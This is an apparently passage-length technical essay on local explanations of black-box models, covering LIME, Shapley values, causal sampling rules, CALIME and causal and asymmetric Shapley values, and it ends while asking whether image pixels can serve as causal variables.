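# Extending causally informed local explanations from tables to images and time series

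## The basics of local explanations and causal models

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. It usually consists of a score for each part of the input, positive if that part pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. The parts depend on the type of data. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) uses the example of a loan applicant who is 24, finished high school, earns 800 and works 20 hours a week, and whose application the bank's model rejects. She can expect an explanation in terms of the columns of her form. If an image classifier labels a photograph "gorilla", the explanation will probably refer to regions of the photograph. If a hospital's program flags a heart trace (the voltage of a heart over some seconds) as an irregular rhythm, the explanation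 will probably refer to stretches of time.

The model in each case is a black box, which here means a trained model that the explainer uses only through its inputs and outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps the internals secret. Often they are not secret, but this makes little difference. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) remark in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a neural network has so many parameters that even someone who has all of them would find it very hard to see how the network made one prediction.

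When only a black box's inputs and outputs are available, a natural way to study it is to change part of an input and see how the output changes. Such a change is called a perturbation, and the perturbed inputs around the original form its neighbourhood. A surrogate is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that approximates the black box on that neighbourhood. People who cannot interpret the black box can still read the surrogate's weights.

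### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that it works for any black box. Its general objective is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ the input, and $g$ a candidate surrogate from some family $G$. The function $\pi_x$ gives more weight to neighbours closer to $x$, $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates.

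For a table with $d$ numeric columns, the default public code does the following, in the description of Garreau and von Luxburg:

1. It cuts each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training rows, and notes which bin the applicant's own value falls into.
2. It makes 5,000 perturbed applicants. For every column separately it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. It also records a row $z_i$ of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the new value landed in the applicant's own bin.
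3. It runs the black box on each perturbed applicant $x_i$.
4. It weights each one by $\pi_i = \exp(-m_i / 2\nu^2)$, where $m_i$ counts the columns whose bin has changed and $\nu$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. It fits a linear surrogate and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

The fit in the last step is a weighted regression:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - \beta^\top z_i \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

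The penalty $\lambda$ is 1 by default and hardly matters with thousands of samples, but the width matters more. At the default that Garreau and von Luxburg give, $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$, the neighbourhood is only loosely local, because a neighbour that differs from the applicant in every column still has a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, about 0.51, however many columns there are. When the width is very large and all weights are equal, the coefficient for a column is 4/3 times the difference between the average output over neighbours in the applicant's bin for that column and the average output over all neighbours.

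For an image, LIME uses superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, instead of columns, and a zero means that LIME has greyed the patch out. For a time series, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of building features from local context, such as moving averages, trends or differences over a rolling window.

Causal methods try to fix a problem in step 2. LIME samples each column independently, so even strong correlations between columns in the training data are missing from the neighbourhood. In Cinquini and Guidotti's example, a perturbed applicant is still 24 but now earns 900 and holds a doctorate.

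### The Shapley value

Another way to turn perturbations into scores comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a team's gains among its players. In an explanation the players are the features, that is, the parts of the input. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

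$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right)$$

The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in random order and crediting each with the change in $v$ when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, and the fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are two orders, so the Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})$. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the output for this input minus the output with no features present, which is usually the model's average output.

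Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this formula. They proved that it is the only additive scoring with three properties: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its proximity weights are replaced with particular weights that depend only on how many features are present. Neither method settles what it means for a feature to be absent.

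### What replaces an absent feature

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so "removing" income from a credit model that takes four numbers means replacing it with another income value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that rely on this kind of removal, with replacements ranging from zeros and grey pixels to blurring and samples from a generative model. The choice of replacement determines $v(S)$ and therefore every score in the explanation.

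Three rules matter most here, and Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, set them side by side. Write $x_S$ for the kept values and $X_R$ for the features that need replacing. In each case $v(S)$ is the average of $f(x_S, X_R)$, and only the source of $X_R$ differs:

- Independent draws take $X_R$ from $P(X_R)$, its distribution in the data as a whole, whatever the kept values are.
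- Conditional sampling takes $X_R$ from $P(X_R \mid X_S = x_S)$, its distribution among cases that share the kept values.
- Draws under an intervention take $X_R$ from $P(X_R \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S))$, the distribution that would result if someone set the kept features to these values from outside.

LIME's tabular sampler goes further than the independent rule by also breaking the dependence among the replaced columns. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that independent and conditional draws give the same $v$ only when the features are mutually independent, which real columns seldom are. They also call the independent rule "interventional", as much of the literature does, for a reason explained below. In what follows, "intervention" means an intervention in the world that produced the data, unless the text says otherwise.

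### Causal models, with two columns as the example

The third rule needs a causal model. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) gives the standard definition. A structural causal model consists of the variables of interest, a noise term for each representing outside influences, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation per variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. The causal graph is a diagram of the model without the equations. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and it has no loops.

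Take years of schooling and monthly income, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that

$$\text{income} = 300 + 50 \times \text{schooling} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise averages zero and does not depend on schooling. The graph has a single arrow, from schooling to income. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. Under do(schooling = 16) the average income becomes 1,100. Under do(income = 2,000) schooling stays exactly as it was, because effects follow an intervention and causes do not. Observing an income of 2,000 is a different matter: it suggests that the person probably had more schooling than most.

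A counterfactual concerns one case rather than a population, and we compute it in three steps. If the applicant has 12 years of schooling and earns 800, we first recover her noise, which is −100 because the equation predicts 900. We then intervene to set schooling to 16. Finally, we recompute her earnings with the same noise, which gives 300 + 800 − 100 = 1,000. The plain intervention gave 1,100 because it averages over everyone's noise instead of using hers.

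Explainable AI also uses the word "counterfactual" more loosely than causal modeling does. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) cite the statement "if your income were above 15,000 dollars, you would get the loan". It identifies a change that would flip the output, and producing it doesn't require a causal model. Their review concluded that the model-agnostic algorithms for generating such statements were not grounded in a causal formalism.

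Now suppose that schooling has no effect on income and that parental wealth increases both. If the table has no column for parental wealth, wealth is a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones. The data can look the same as before, with average income 50 higher for each extra year of schooling, but setting a person's schooling would not change their income. If average schooling among applicants is 14 years, average income is 1,000 in both cases. The three rules then fill in a missing income for someone with 12 years of schooling as follows.

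| What links the columns | Independent draws, average | Conditional sampling, average | Under do(schooling = 12), average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling raises income | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Parental wealth raises both | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only the last column of the table changes with the causal graph. This makes the third rule attractive, but it also means the analyst has to know which graph is correct. The graph may come from experts or from causal discovery, which infers it from data. Karimi lists hidden common causes among the ongoing difficulties of causal discovery.

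### Which rule is right?

Researchers disagree substantively about which sampling rule to use. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional sampling is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability. Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP with conditional sampling, but because conditional distributions are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation (independent draws) was right and the definition (conditional sampling) was wrong. Suppose two inputs are always equal to each other and are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second input. When both inputs are 1, conditional sampling gives $v(\{2\}) = 1$ against a baseline of 1/2, because the second input determines the first. The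 second feature then receives a Shapley value of 1/4, whereas under independent draws it receives zero. Conditional sampling therefore gives credit to an input the model does not use, which is hard to defend in an explanation of the model.

Janzing and colleagues then distinguish a person's real income from the number someone types into the program. Typing in a different number does not change the other entries on the form. Intervening on some of the program's inputs therefore leaves the rest at their usual joint distribution, and the third rule becomes the same as the first. This is why many papers call independent draws "interventional". Heskes and colleagues accept this reasoning but reject the distinction. They object that an explanation that ignores real-world links gives no credit to a root cause that affects the output only through other features, and that people do not usually assign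 causes that way. Their causal Shapley values use the third rule with real-world links.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favours being true to the model for most uses, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. That seems right for an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's program reads a certain column. It is less helpful to an applicant who wonders what four more years of schooling would have done for her, because schooling would have changed her income as well. The rules answer different questions, and a causal graph of the world is useful only for questions like hers.

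### Inputs unlike the data

A second reason to account for the links between features, which applies to the auditor too, is that ignoring them can produce off-distribution inputs. These are unlike anything in the black box's data, such as the 24-year-old with a doctorate. Training constrains a model's outputs only where there are examples. Elsewhere the output depends on how the model extrapolates, and two models that agree on every real applicant may disagree widely on such an input. A surrogate fitted to a neighbourhood full of these cases will mix that extrapolation into its coefficients, and the explanation may describe behaviour that no real applicant would encounter. Sarpong and Commey list such perturbations among the common failure modes of attribution methods.

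Conditional sampling avoids the problem if the sampler is accurate, but interventions avoid only part of it. The intervention do(schooling = 16) also changes income, so the result is a plausible applicant. But do(income = 5,000) leaves her with 12 years of schooling and a 20-hour week, a combination the bank may never have seen. A perturbation can be consistent with every arrow in the graph and still be off-distribution, so causal correctness and plausibility need separate checks.

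Cinquini and Guidotti's method, CALIME, generates LIME's neighbourhood from a causal graph, and they close by asking how far the idea could extend to images and time series. The answer depends on what must be true of the data for causal links to be usable in generating perturbations. The schooling example assumed that each column meant the same thing in every row, that it made sense to set one column and let another respond, and that an equation for the response existed and did not hide a common cause. A photograph and a heart trace also reach the model as lists of numbers, but it is far from obvious that those numbers are variables in this sense.

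## How causal structure is used to explain predictions on tables

CALIME keeps most of LIME but replaces the step that generates neighbours. LIME draws every column independently, whereas CALIME looks for a causal graph among the columns, changes only those with no causes in that graph, and recomputes the columns that depend on them.

### CALIME step by step

The method needs the input $x$, the black box $b$, a reference table, the number $k$ of columns allowed in the explanation, and the number $N$ of neighbours. Cinquini and Guidotti give the algorithm in ten lines, which amount to these steps:

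1. Infer a causal graph from the reference table.
2. For each root column (one with no arrow pointing to it), fit a probability distribution to its values.
3. For every other column, train a regressor, a model that predicts the column from its direct causes.
4. To make a neighbour $z$, copy the applicant's row, pick at least two root columns at random, and draw new values for them from their distributions.
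5. Working down the graph, recompute each column that has a changed column among its direct causes. Leave the rest alone.
6. Give the neighbour the weight $w = \exp(-\pi(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\pi$ is a distance and $\sigma$ a width.
7. Once there are $N$ neighbours, run the black box on them and fit a linear surrogate by Lasso. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Lasso is a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero:

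$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \left( b(z_i) - \beta^\top z_i \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

In the loan example, the graph has an arrow from age to education. A neighbour whose age stays at 24 therefore keeps her high-school education, and the 24-year-old with a doctorate is no longer in the neighbourhood.

Steps 1 to 3 come from an earlier tool, GENCDA, which Cinquini, Giannotti and Guidotti (2023), in *Boosting Synthetic Data Generation with Effective Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, built to produce synthetic tables. Its causal discovery assumes that each column equals some function of its direct causes plus independent noise:

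$$x^{(j)} = f_j(\mathrm{pa}(j)) + \nu^{(j)}$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ stands for the direct causes of column $j$ and $\nu^{(j)}$ for its noise. To orient an arrow between two dependent columns $U$ and $V$, the algorithm predicts $V$ from $U$ and tests whether the prediction errors are independent of $U$, then repeats the test with the columns swapped. If only the prediction of $V$ from $U$ leaves independent errors, the algorithm draws the arrow from $U$ to $V$. If both directions pass or both fail, it leaves the arrow unoriented. Both would pass in the schooling and income example if schooling and the noise followed bell curves, because such a linear relation fits equally well in both directions. The method relies on curved relations and on noise that is not bell-shaped.

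Testing all combinations of columns is feasible only up to about seven columns. Cinquini and colleagues therefore added a filter that cuts each column into ten bins and finds combinations of bins that occur together in at least 5% of the rows. The causal tests then run only on columns that appear in such a combination, at most three at a time. With four columns, the full search took 115 seconds and the filtered search about 1 second. With five, the full search was still running after an hour. On 100 synthetic tables with known graphs, 91% of the arrows the filtered search reported were correct on average, but it found only 51% of the true arrows. If the search misses a column's only incoming arrow, CALIME's sampler treats that column as a root and redraws it independently, as LIME would.

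### Samples that are not counterfactuals

Step 3 averages the predictions of four regressors of different types to get the recomputed value, without adding any noise back in. The earlier applicant has 12 years of schooling and earns 800, which is 100 less than the equation predicts. If CALIME draws 16 years of schooling for her, an accurate regressor returns 1,100, but her counterfactual income is 1,000.

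The difference also affects small changes. If schooling rises from 12 to 12.5 years, the regressor returns 925, so her income rises by 125, although the extra half-year accounts for only 25. The other 100 appears because the sampler drops her own noise. CALIME also gives every neighbour with 16 years of schooling the same income, so these values are not random draws under an intervention, which would scatter around 1,100.

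This lack of scatter has a further consequence, which an extreme case makes clear. Suppose a table has a parent column $P$ and a child column $C$, that $C = 2P$ in every row, and that the black box simply returns $C$. CALIME never changes $C$ by itself, so $C = 2P$ in every neighbour as well. The surrogate is then

$$w_P P + w_C C = (w_P + 2 w_C) P$$

and any pair of weights with $w_P + 2w_C = 2$ imitates the black box perfectly. The neighbourhood cannot separate the two columns, however many neighbours it contains. What separates them is the penalty, together with the units in which someone happened to record the columns:

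| Surrogate, with a very small penalty | Weight of P | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, columns as they stand | 0 | 1 |
| Lasso, C recorded in units four times as large | 2 | 0 |
| Ridge (penalty on squared weights), columns as they stand | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Lasso, both columns rescaled to the same spread | any split | any split |

In the second row, Lasso puts all the weight on a column that the black box does not use, because a weight of 2 on $P$ incurs a smaller penalty than the weight of 4 now required on $C$. In the last row, the two columns have become identical, so the result depends on how the fitting program breaks ties.

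The direct effect, which holds the other inputs fixed, is 0 for $P$ and 1 for $C$. The total effect, which includes the consequences for other inputs, is 2 for $P$ and 1 for $C$. The total effects do not satisfy the equation, since 2 + 2 × 1 is 4, so no penalty could make this surrogate return them. LIME varies the columns separately and gets the direct effects right here, but it has to query the black box on pairs such as $P = 3$, $C = 20$ that no real row contains.

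Keeping the applicant's own noise would not resolve the ambiguity, because the child would still move in step with its parent, only shifted by a constant. Drawing fresh noise for the child would help, as would sometimes setting its value independently of its parent. In real tables the regressors are usually nonlinear, so a linear surrogate can partly tell parent from child and the ambiguity is less severe.

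Cinquini and Guidotti show one explanation in detail, for a banknote that the black box had to classify as real or forged. The inferred graph ran from entropy to variance to curtosis, and CALIME gave variance and curtosis much higher scores than LIME did. Cinquini and Guidotti attribute the higher scores to the causal graph. But if variance and curtosis both follow from entropy in the neighbourhood, the scores could also reflect how Lasso distributes weight among correlated columns.

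### How CALIME performed

Cinquini and Guidotti tested CALIME on five small tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, with 4 to 30 columns and between 569 and 19,020 rows. The black boxes were random forests and neural networks. They measured fidelity as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is perfect. They also ran two other variants of LIME. F-LIME takes its neighbours from a generative network trained on the table, and D-LIME takes them from clusters of real rows. Neither uses a causal graph. For four of the tables they report these values of $R^2$:

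| Table | LIME | D-LIME | F-LIME | CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | .657 | .608 | .643 | .661 |
| wine-red | .489 | .611 | .625 | .683 |
| statlog | .398 | .413 | .446 | .453 |
| wdbc | .650 | .705 | .715 | .726 |

CALIME has the highest $R^2$ on every table, but its lead over LIME ranges from almost nothing on banknote to .194 on wine-red. F-LIME achieves about 70% of that gain on wine-red and over 85% on statlog and wdbc, so a sampler that imitates the joint distribution without causal arrows can achieve most of the improvement on those tables. No experiment tests CALIME with the arrows reversed, which would show directly whether their direction contributes anything. Each $R^2$ is also measured on the method's own neighbourhood, so a method can score better by generating neighbours that are easier to fit.

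The result for wdbc, a table of breast-tumour measurements, is mixed. When Cinquini and Guidotti varied the number of columns in the explanation, CALIME did slightly worse than LIME. With all 30 columns and the neural network, LIME scored .44 and CALIME .41, and they do not reconcile these figures with the .650 and .726 above. They had set aside 141 rows of wdbc for discovering a graph among 30 columns, which is very little data.

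The neighbours were more realistic. The average distance from a neighbour to the most similar real row fell from .234 to .092 on wine-red and from .188 to .085 on banknote, but only from .340 to .298 on wdbc.

Cinquini and Guidotti measured stability by comparing each input with its five nearest cases and dividing the difference between the explanations by the difference between the inputs. A low value means that similar applicants get similar explanations. LIME was at least as stable as CALIME for explanations with up to four columns, and CALIME was more stable above four. CALIME was also about ten times slower than LIME, which took less than a second, because CALIME has to find the graph and fit the distributions and regressors. Those steps depend only on the reference table, so an implementation could do them once and reuse the results for every applicant. Cinquini and Guidotti leave categorical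 columns, images and time series as future work.

### Causal Shapley values

Shapley values offer another way to use the graph, and one that avoids the ambiguity between $P$ and $C$. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues use the ordinary Shapley formula and fill in absent columns by draws under an intervention, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)]$. If the graph is complete and no hidden common causes exist, these draws come from

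$$P(X_R \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \in R} P(X_j \mid \mathrm{pa}(j))$$

Each absent column $j$ takes a random value from its distribution given its direct causes. Causes that are present keep the applicant's values, and absent causes take freshly drawn values. Unlike CALIME, the formula includes noise in the draws and sets every column on its own at some point, including columns that have causes. When $C = 2P$ and the black box returns $C$, the two columns receive equal credit, whatever their units.

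The schooling example shows how the choice of rule changes the scores. Suppose the black box returns the applicant's income. Her income is 800 and the average is 1,000, so the two scores must add up to −200. If schooling raises income, $v(\{\text{schooling}\})$ is 900 under the causal rule and $v(\{\text{income}\})$ is 800. Schooling's score is −50, the average of its credit when it comes first (900 − 1,000 = −100) and when it comes second (800 − 800 = 0). The table also includes the asymmetric values, defined below.

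| Shapley values | Schooling raises income | Parental wealth raises both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | schooling 0, income −200 | schooling 0, income −200 |
| Conditional sampling | schooling −50, income −150 | schooling −50, income −150 |
| Causal | schooling −50, income −150 | schooling 0, income −200 |
| Asymmetric | schooling −100, income −100 | schooling −50, income −150 |

Only the causal values give schooling a score of zero when it has no influence on income. Heskes and colleagues also split each causal score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when the column takes its value and the absent columns keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the absent columns respond. Schooling's −50 is entirely indirect because this black box uses only income. Independent draws can produce only direct effects.

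Whether the causal and conditional rules differ depends on which variable the model predicts. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which $X$ influences $M$ and $M$ influences $Y$. The two rules give the same scores for a model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ and $M$, but different scores for a model that predicts $M$ from $X$ and $Y$. In the second model, when only $Y = 1$ is present, conditional sampling gives 0.889 because a high $Y$ suggests a high $X$, while the causal rule gives 0.75 because setting $Y$ does not affect $X$. Many tables resemble this second case, because a model that predicts a disease usually relies on symptoms that the disease causes.

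Heskes and colleagues do not require the full causal graph, which few analysts know. Instead, the user supplies a partial order by sorting the columns into groups, where earlier groups may influence later ones. For each group, the user also specifies whether its columns depend on each other through a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one column changes the others in its group only if they influence one another.

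In a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, the assumed causal order is the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, both had temperatures of about 13 degrees and predictions of about 6,200 rentals. With independent draws, the explanations for the two days were almost identical and relied on temperature. The causal values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and so distinguished a mild December day from a cool October one. This matches how most people would describe the two days, but the paper leaves it to future user studies to test whether people find such explanations more useful.

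Causal discovery can replace the user's knowledge, but the evidence that this improves the scores is weak. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph with the PC algorithm, which removes links between columns that are independent once others are known. One of its tests reveals columns to the model in order of importance and measures how well the model then separates the classes. On the first dataset, *Causal SHAP* scored .8594 and conditional sampling .8589, but each figure had a spread of more than .02, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

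### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, put the causal knowledge somewhere else. They keep conditional sampling as the value function and change which orders count. Instead of averaging a column's credit equally over all orders, they give each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\, \Delta_i(\pi)$$

Here $\Delta_i(\pi)$ is the change in $v$ when column $i$ enters in the order $\pi$, and the weights add up to 1.

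In the version that favours root causes, $w$ is zero for any order in which an effect comes before a known cause, and equal for all the others. In the schooling example, this leaves only the order in which schooling enters first, so schooling is assigned the full −100 and income is assigned what is left. The user needs to supply only the parts of the causal order they know, and if they know none, the formula returns the usual Shapley values.

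Asymmetric Shapley values give up the axiom of symmetry, which requires equal scores for two columns that contribute equally to every coalition. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that if one column fully determines another, an explanation may reasonably credit only the cause.

They tested the idea on census data with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight columns, such as education and marital status. Averaged over the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model depends on. This finding is significant for someone looking for discrimination, and independent draws would largely hide it.

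Asymmetric values also have weaknesses. They use conditional sampling, which cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, so schooling still gets −50 in the parental-wealth column of the table above. They also change when an arrow of zero strength is added to the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding a zero-strength arrow between the inputs leaves the data unchanged, but the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2.

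### Cost and software

The number of column subsets doubles with each added column, so exact Shapley values quickly become slow to compute. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) use the causal graph to reduce the computation. Once a column is fixed, setting anything that acts only through it changes nothing, so many subsets are redundant. Grouping these leaves between $d$ and $2^d$ distinct values to compute for $d$ columns. The researchers also prove that if the data and graph determine the effect of setting each column alone, the same data and graph determine the effect of setting any combination.

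Their savings apply to a real-world outcome with few direct causes. But when a black box reads every column, each column has an arrow to the model's output, so none of the $2^d$ subsets of columns is redundant and all must still be evaluated.

Asymmetric values can take less computation because there are fewer orders to consider. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) found cases where ordinary Shapley values are intractable but asymmetric ones take polynomial time, such as decision trees on data in which a single column influences all the others. They warn that a Bayesian network, a graph that describes a joint distribution, can fit the data perfectly without its arrows being causal.

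The *shapr* package (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) computes conditional, causal and asymmetric Shapley values, whereas nearly all other packages offer only independent draws.

### Does explaining a model require a causal graph of the world?

Janzing and colleagues hold that explaining a prediction does not require knowing how the inputs affect one another. They look only at the program, whose inputs cause its output by construction. Setting some of these inputs does not change the others, so they favour drawing the remaining inputs independently of the ones that were set. The resulting scores are the same whether schooling causes income, income causes schooling, or parental wealth causes both.

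They supported this with linear models, defining the correct score of a column as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. Over 1,000 random runs on data from smartphone users, independent draws came closer to these scores than conditional sampling did. The experiment confirms that independent draws recover coefficients, but it cannot show that an explanation should contain coefficients, because the definition of a correct score already includes that assumption.

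Karimi appears to hold the opposite view, that explanation requires the true causal model. He lists six questions that explanations are meant to answer. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), two concern the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have been different for another input). His theorem is that a causal model that differs from the true one in any equation or noise distribution must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

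The theorem is weaker than it sounds because Karimi assumes that the six questions together distinguish any two causal models, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The theorem also covers only exact answers to all six questions together, so someone might still be able to answer one of them perfectly without the true model. Karimi assigns questions about a model's architecture or feature weights to the causal model of the program, not of the world. He calls the full causal model an ideal that is rarely accessible, and he accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases.

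There is little disagreement, then, on the question that Janzing and colleagues ask. Consider the black box that returns $C$, on data where $C = 2P$. An auditor can vary the inputs to establish that the program reads $C$, and no fact about the world will change that answer. An applicant who asks what happens if she raises $P$ by 1 needs to know whether $P$ causes $C$. If it does, the output rises by 2, but if a hidden cause drives both columns, the output does not change.

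CALIME mixes the two questions. It uses a causal graph of the world to choose neighbours, then fits a regression whose coefficients normally mean "the effect of this input with the others held fixed". But the other inputs don't stay fixed across these neighbours, so it is safest to read the scores as describing how the output varies among realistic applicants near this one.

### What these methods assume about a table

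The methods differ in which of the following conditions they require. CALIME requires nearly all of them, while Shapley values computed with an expert's graph avoid some.

1. **Columns with a fixed meaning.** Income is income in every row. Without this, an arrow from schooling to income would not refer to the same two quantities from one applicant to the next.
2. **Many comparable, independent rows.** The independence tests, distributions and regressors all learn from other cases that follow the same equations. *ABLE* (2025), which uses CALIME as a baseline, notes that it requires a reference dataset for this reason.
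3. **Few variables.** Cinquini and colleagues tested their graph search on synthetic tables of 5 to 20 columns, and CALIME's largest table had 30. Expert knowledge runs out as well: Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*, which extends causal Shapley values from single predictions to whole models, consider it hardly realistic to infer a complete causal model and use partial orders instead.
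4. **No hidden common causes and no feedback.** CALIME's graph search assumes both, and also that the way rows entered the table has not created misleading dependences. Causal Shapley values can accommodate hidden causes and feedback within a group of columns, if the user knows which of them is present.
5. **Continuous values with additive noise.** CALIME's search orients arrows by examining what remains after it subtracts a prediction. A category such as "married" leaves nothing to subtract from. Causal Shapley values do not need this assumption, though Heskes and colleagues used a multivariate bell curve in their own implementation.
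6. **Columns that can be set one at a time.** It must make sense to change one column, leave its causes alone and let its effects respond. CALIME needs this only for root columns, and causal Shapley values need it for every column.

Three of CALIME's test tables don't fit this list easily, because their columns are statistics computed from images. The banknote columns describe digital pictures of banknotes, each row of statlog describes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels from an outdoor photograph, and wdbc describes cell nuclei in a digitised image of a tissue sample. Cinquini and Guidotti treat all three as ordinary tables, which they are in format.

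An arrow between two such columns is much harder to interpret. Cinquini and Guidotti read the graph from entropy to variance to curtosis as a reflection of the physical process that makes a banknote look genuine or forged. But a program computes all of these numbers from the same picture, which is a common cause of every column and is missing from the table. Even where one number enters the formula for another, as variance does in the usual formula for kurtosis, the link is arithmetic, not physical. Changing the entropy requires changing pixels. Many different pixel changes would produce the same new entropy but affect the variance differently, so do(entropy = 1) has no definite result until someone specifies which pixels to alter.

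In wdbc the links are partly geometric. The table includes the radius, perimeter and area of the nuclei, and a nucleus with a larger radius has a larger area because both measure the same shape. An arrow from radius to area would fit the data very well, and so would the reverse. Either would help a sampler avoid impossible nuclei, which may be why CALIME's neighbours were more realistic on these tables. But a claim about causes would have to refer to what produced the picture, such as the paper and ink of the banknote or the disease in the tissue.

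## Can pixels be variables in a causal graph?

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 × 224, or 50,176 positions with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. To try CALIME on images, we could treat every position as a column and every photograph in a reference collection as a row. The result has the format of a table, so causal discovery, the first step of the method, can at least begin.

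### Causal discovery on a grid of pixels

The 50,176 positions form about 1.26 billion pairs. At a thousand tests per second, testing each pair once would take two weeks. CALIME's search also tests columns three at a time, and there are about 21 trillion sets of three. An analyst could test only pixels that are side by side or one above the other, which would leave 99,904 pairs, a number an ordinary computer can handle.

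A harder problem is that a pixel's position has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 60, column 90 shows an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. A regressor that predicts a neighbouring pixel from this one will learn that adjacent pixels usually have similar colours, whatever they show. It will learn almost nothing about two positions far apart. They may show a cat's two ears in one photograph, but they show unrelated things in the others, so no equation can link them across images.

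It would also be hard to orient an arrow with these tests, because they rely on a difference between the two directions of prediction. Most scenes are about as likely as their mirror images. Mirroring a photograph swaps its two middle columns, so for two pixels side by side in the middle of a row, the left one predicts the right one just as well as the reverse. Both directions pass or both fail, so the search draws no arrow. Vertical neighbours lack this symmetry, because light tends to come from above and sky lies over ground. A test might return an arrow there, but the arrow would reflect how scenes are arranged, not an influence of one pixel on another.

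Neighbouring pixels have similar colours mainly because they show the same surface under the same light. Suppose two pixels show a white wall lit by one lamp. When the first is bright, the second is usually bright too. But if someone puts a black sticker on the patch of wall that the first pixel shows, the second does not change. As in the parental-wealth example, the two are correlated because of a hidden common cause, here the lamp. CALIME assumes that there are no such causes, but photographs contain many.

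If the correct graph has no arrows between pixels, causal methods no longer differ from ordinary ones. CALIME would treat every pixel as a root and redraw it from its own distribution, producing coloured speckle, much as LIME's tabular sampler would. Causal Shapley values would fill the masked part of a picture with the matching part of another photograph chosen at random. When pixels are related only through unobserved common causes, intervening on the visible pixels doesn't change the distribution of the masked ones, so the masked pixels are drawn independently of the visible ones.

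Adding larger features, such as "ear", as extra nodes would not supply the missing arrows. According to *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), pixels make up the features of an image, as atoms make up a table, rather than causing them. Two things can be causally related only if someone could change one without changing the other, at least to some extent, and nobody can change the look of an ear without changing its pixels. The same problem arose with entropy and variance in the banknote data.

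### The case for pixel independence

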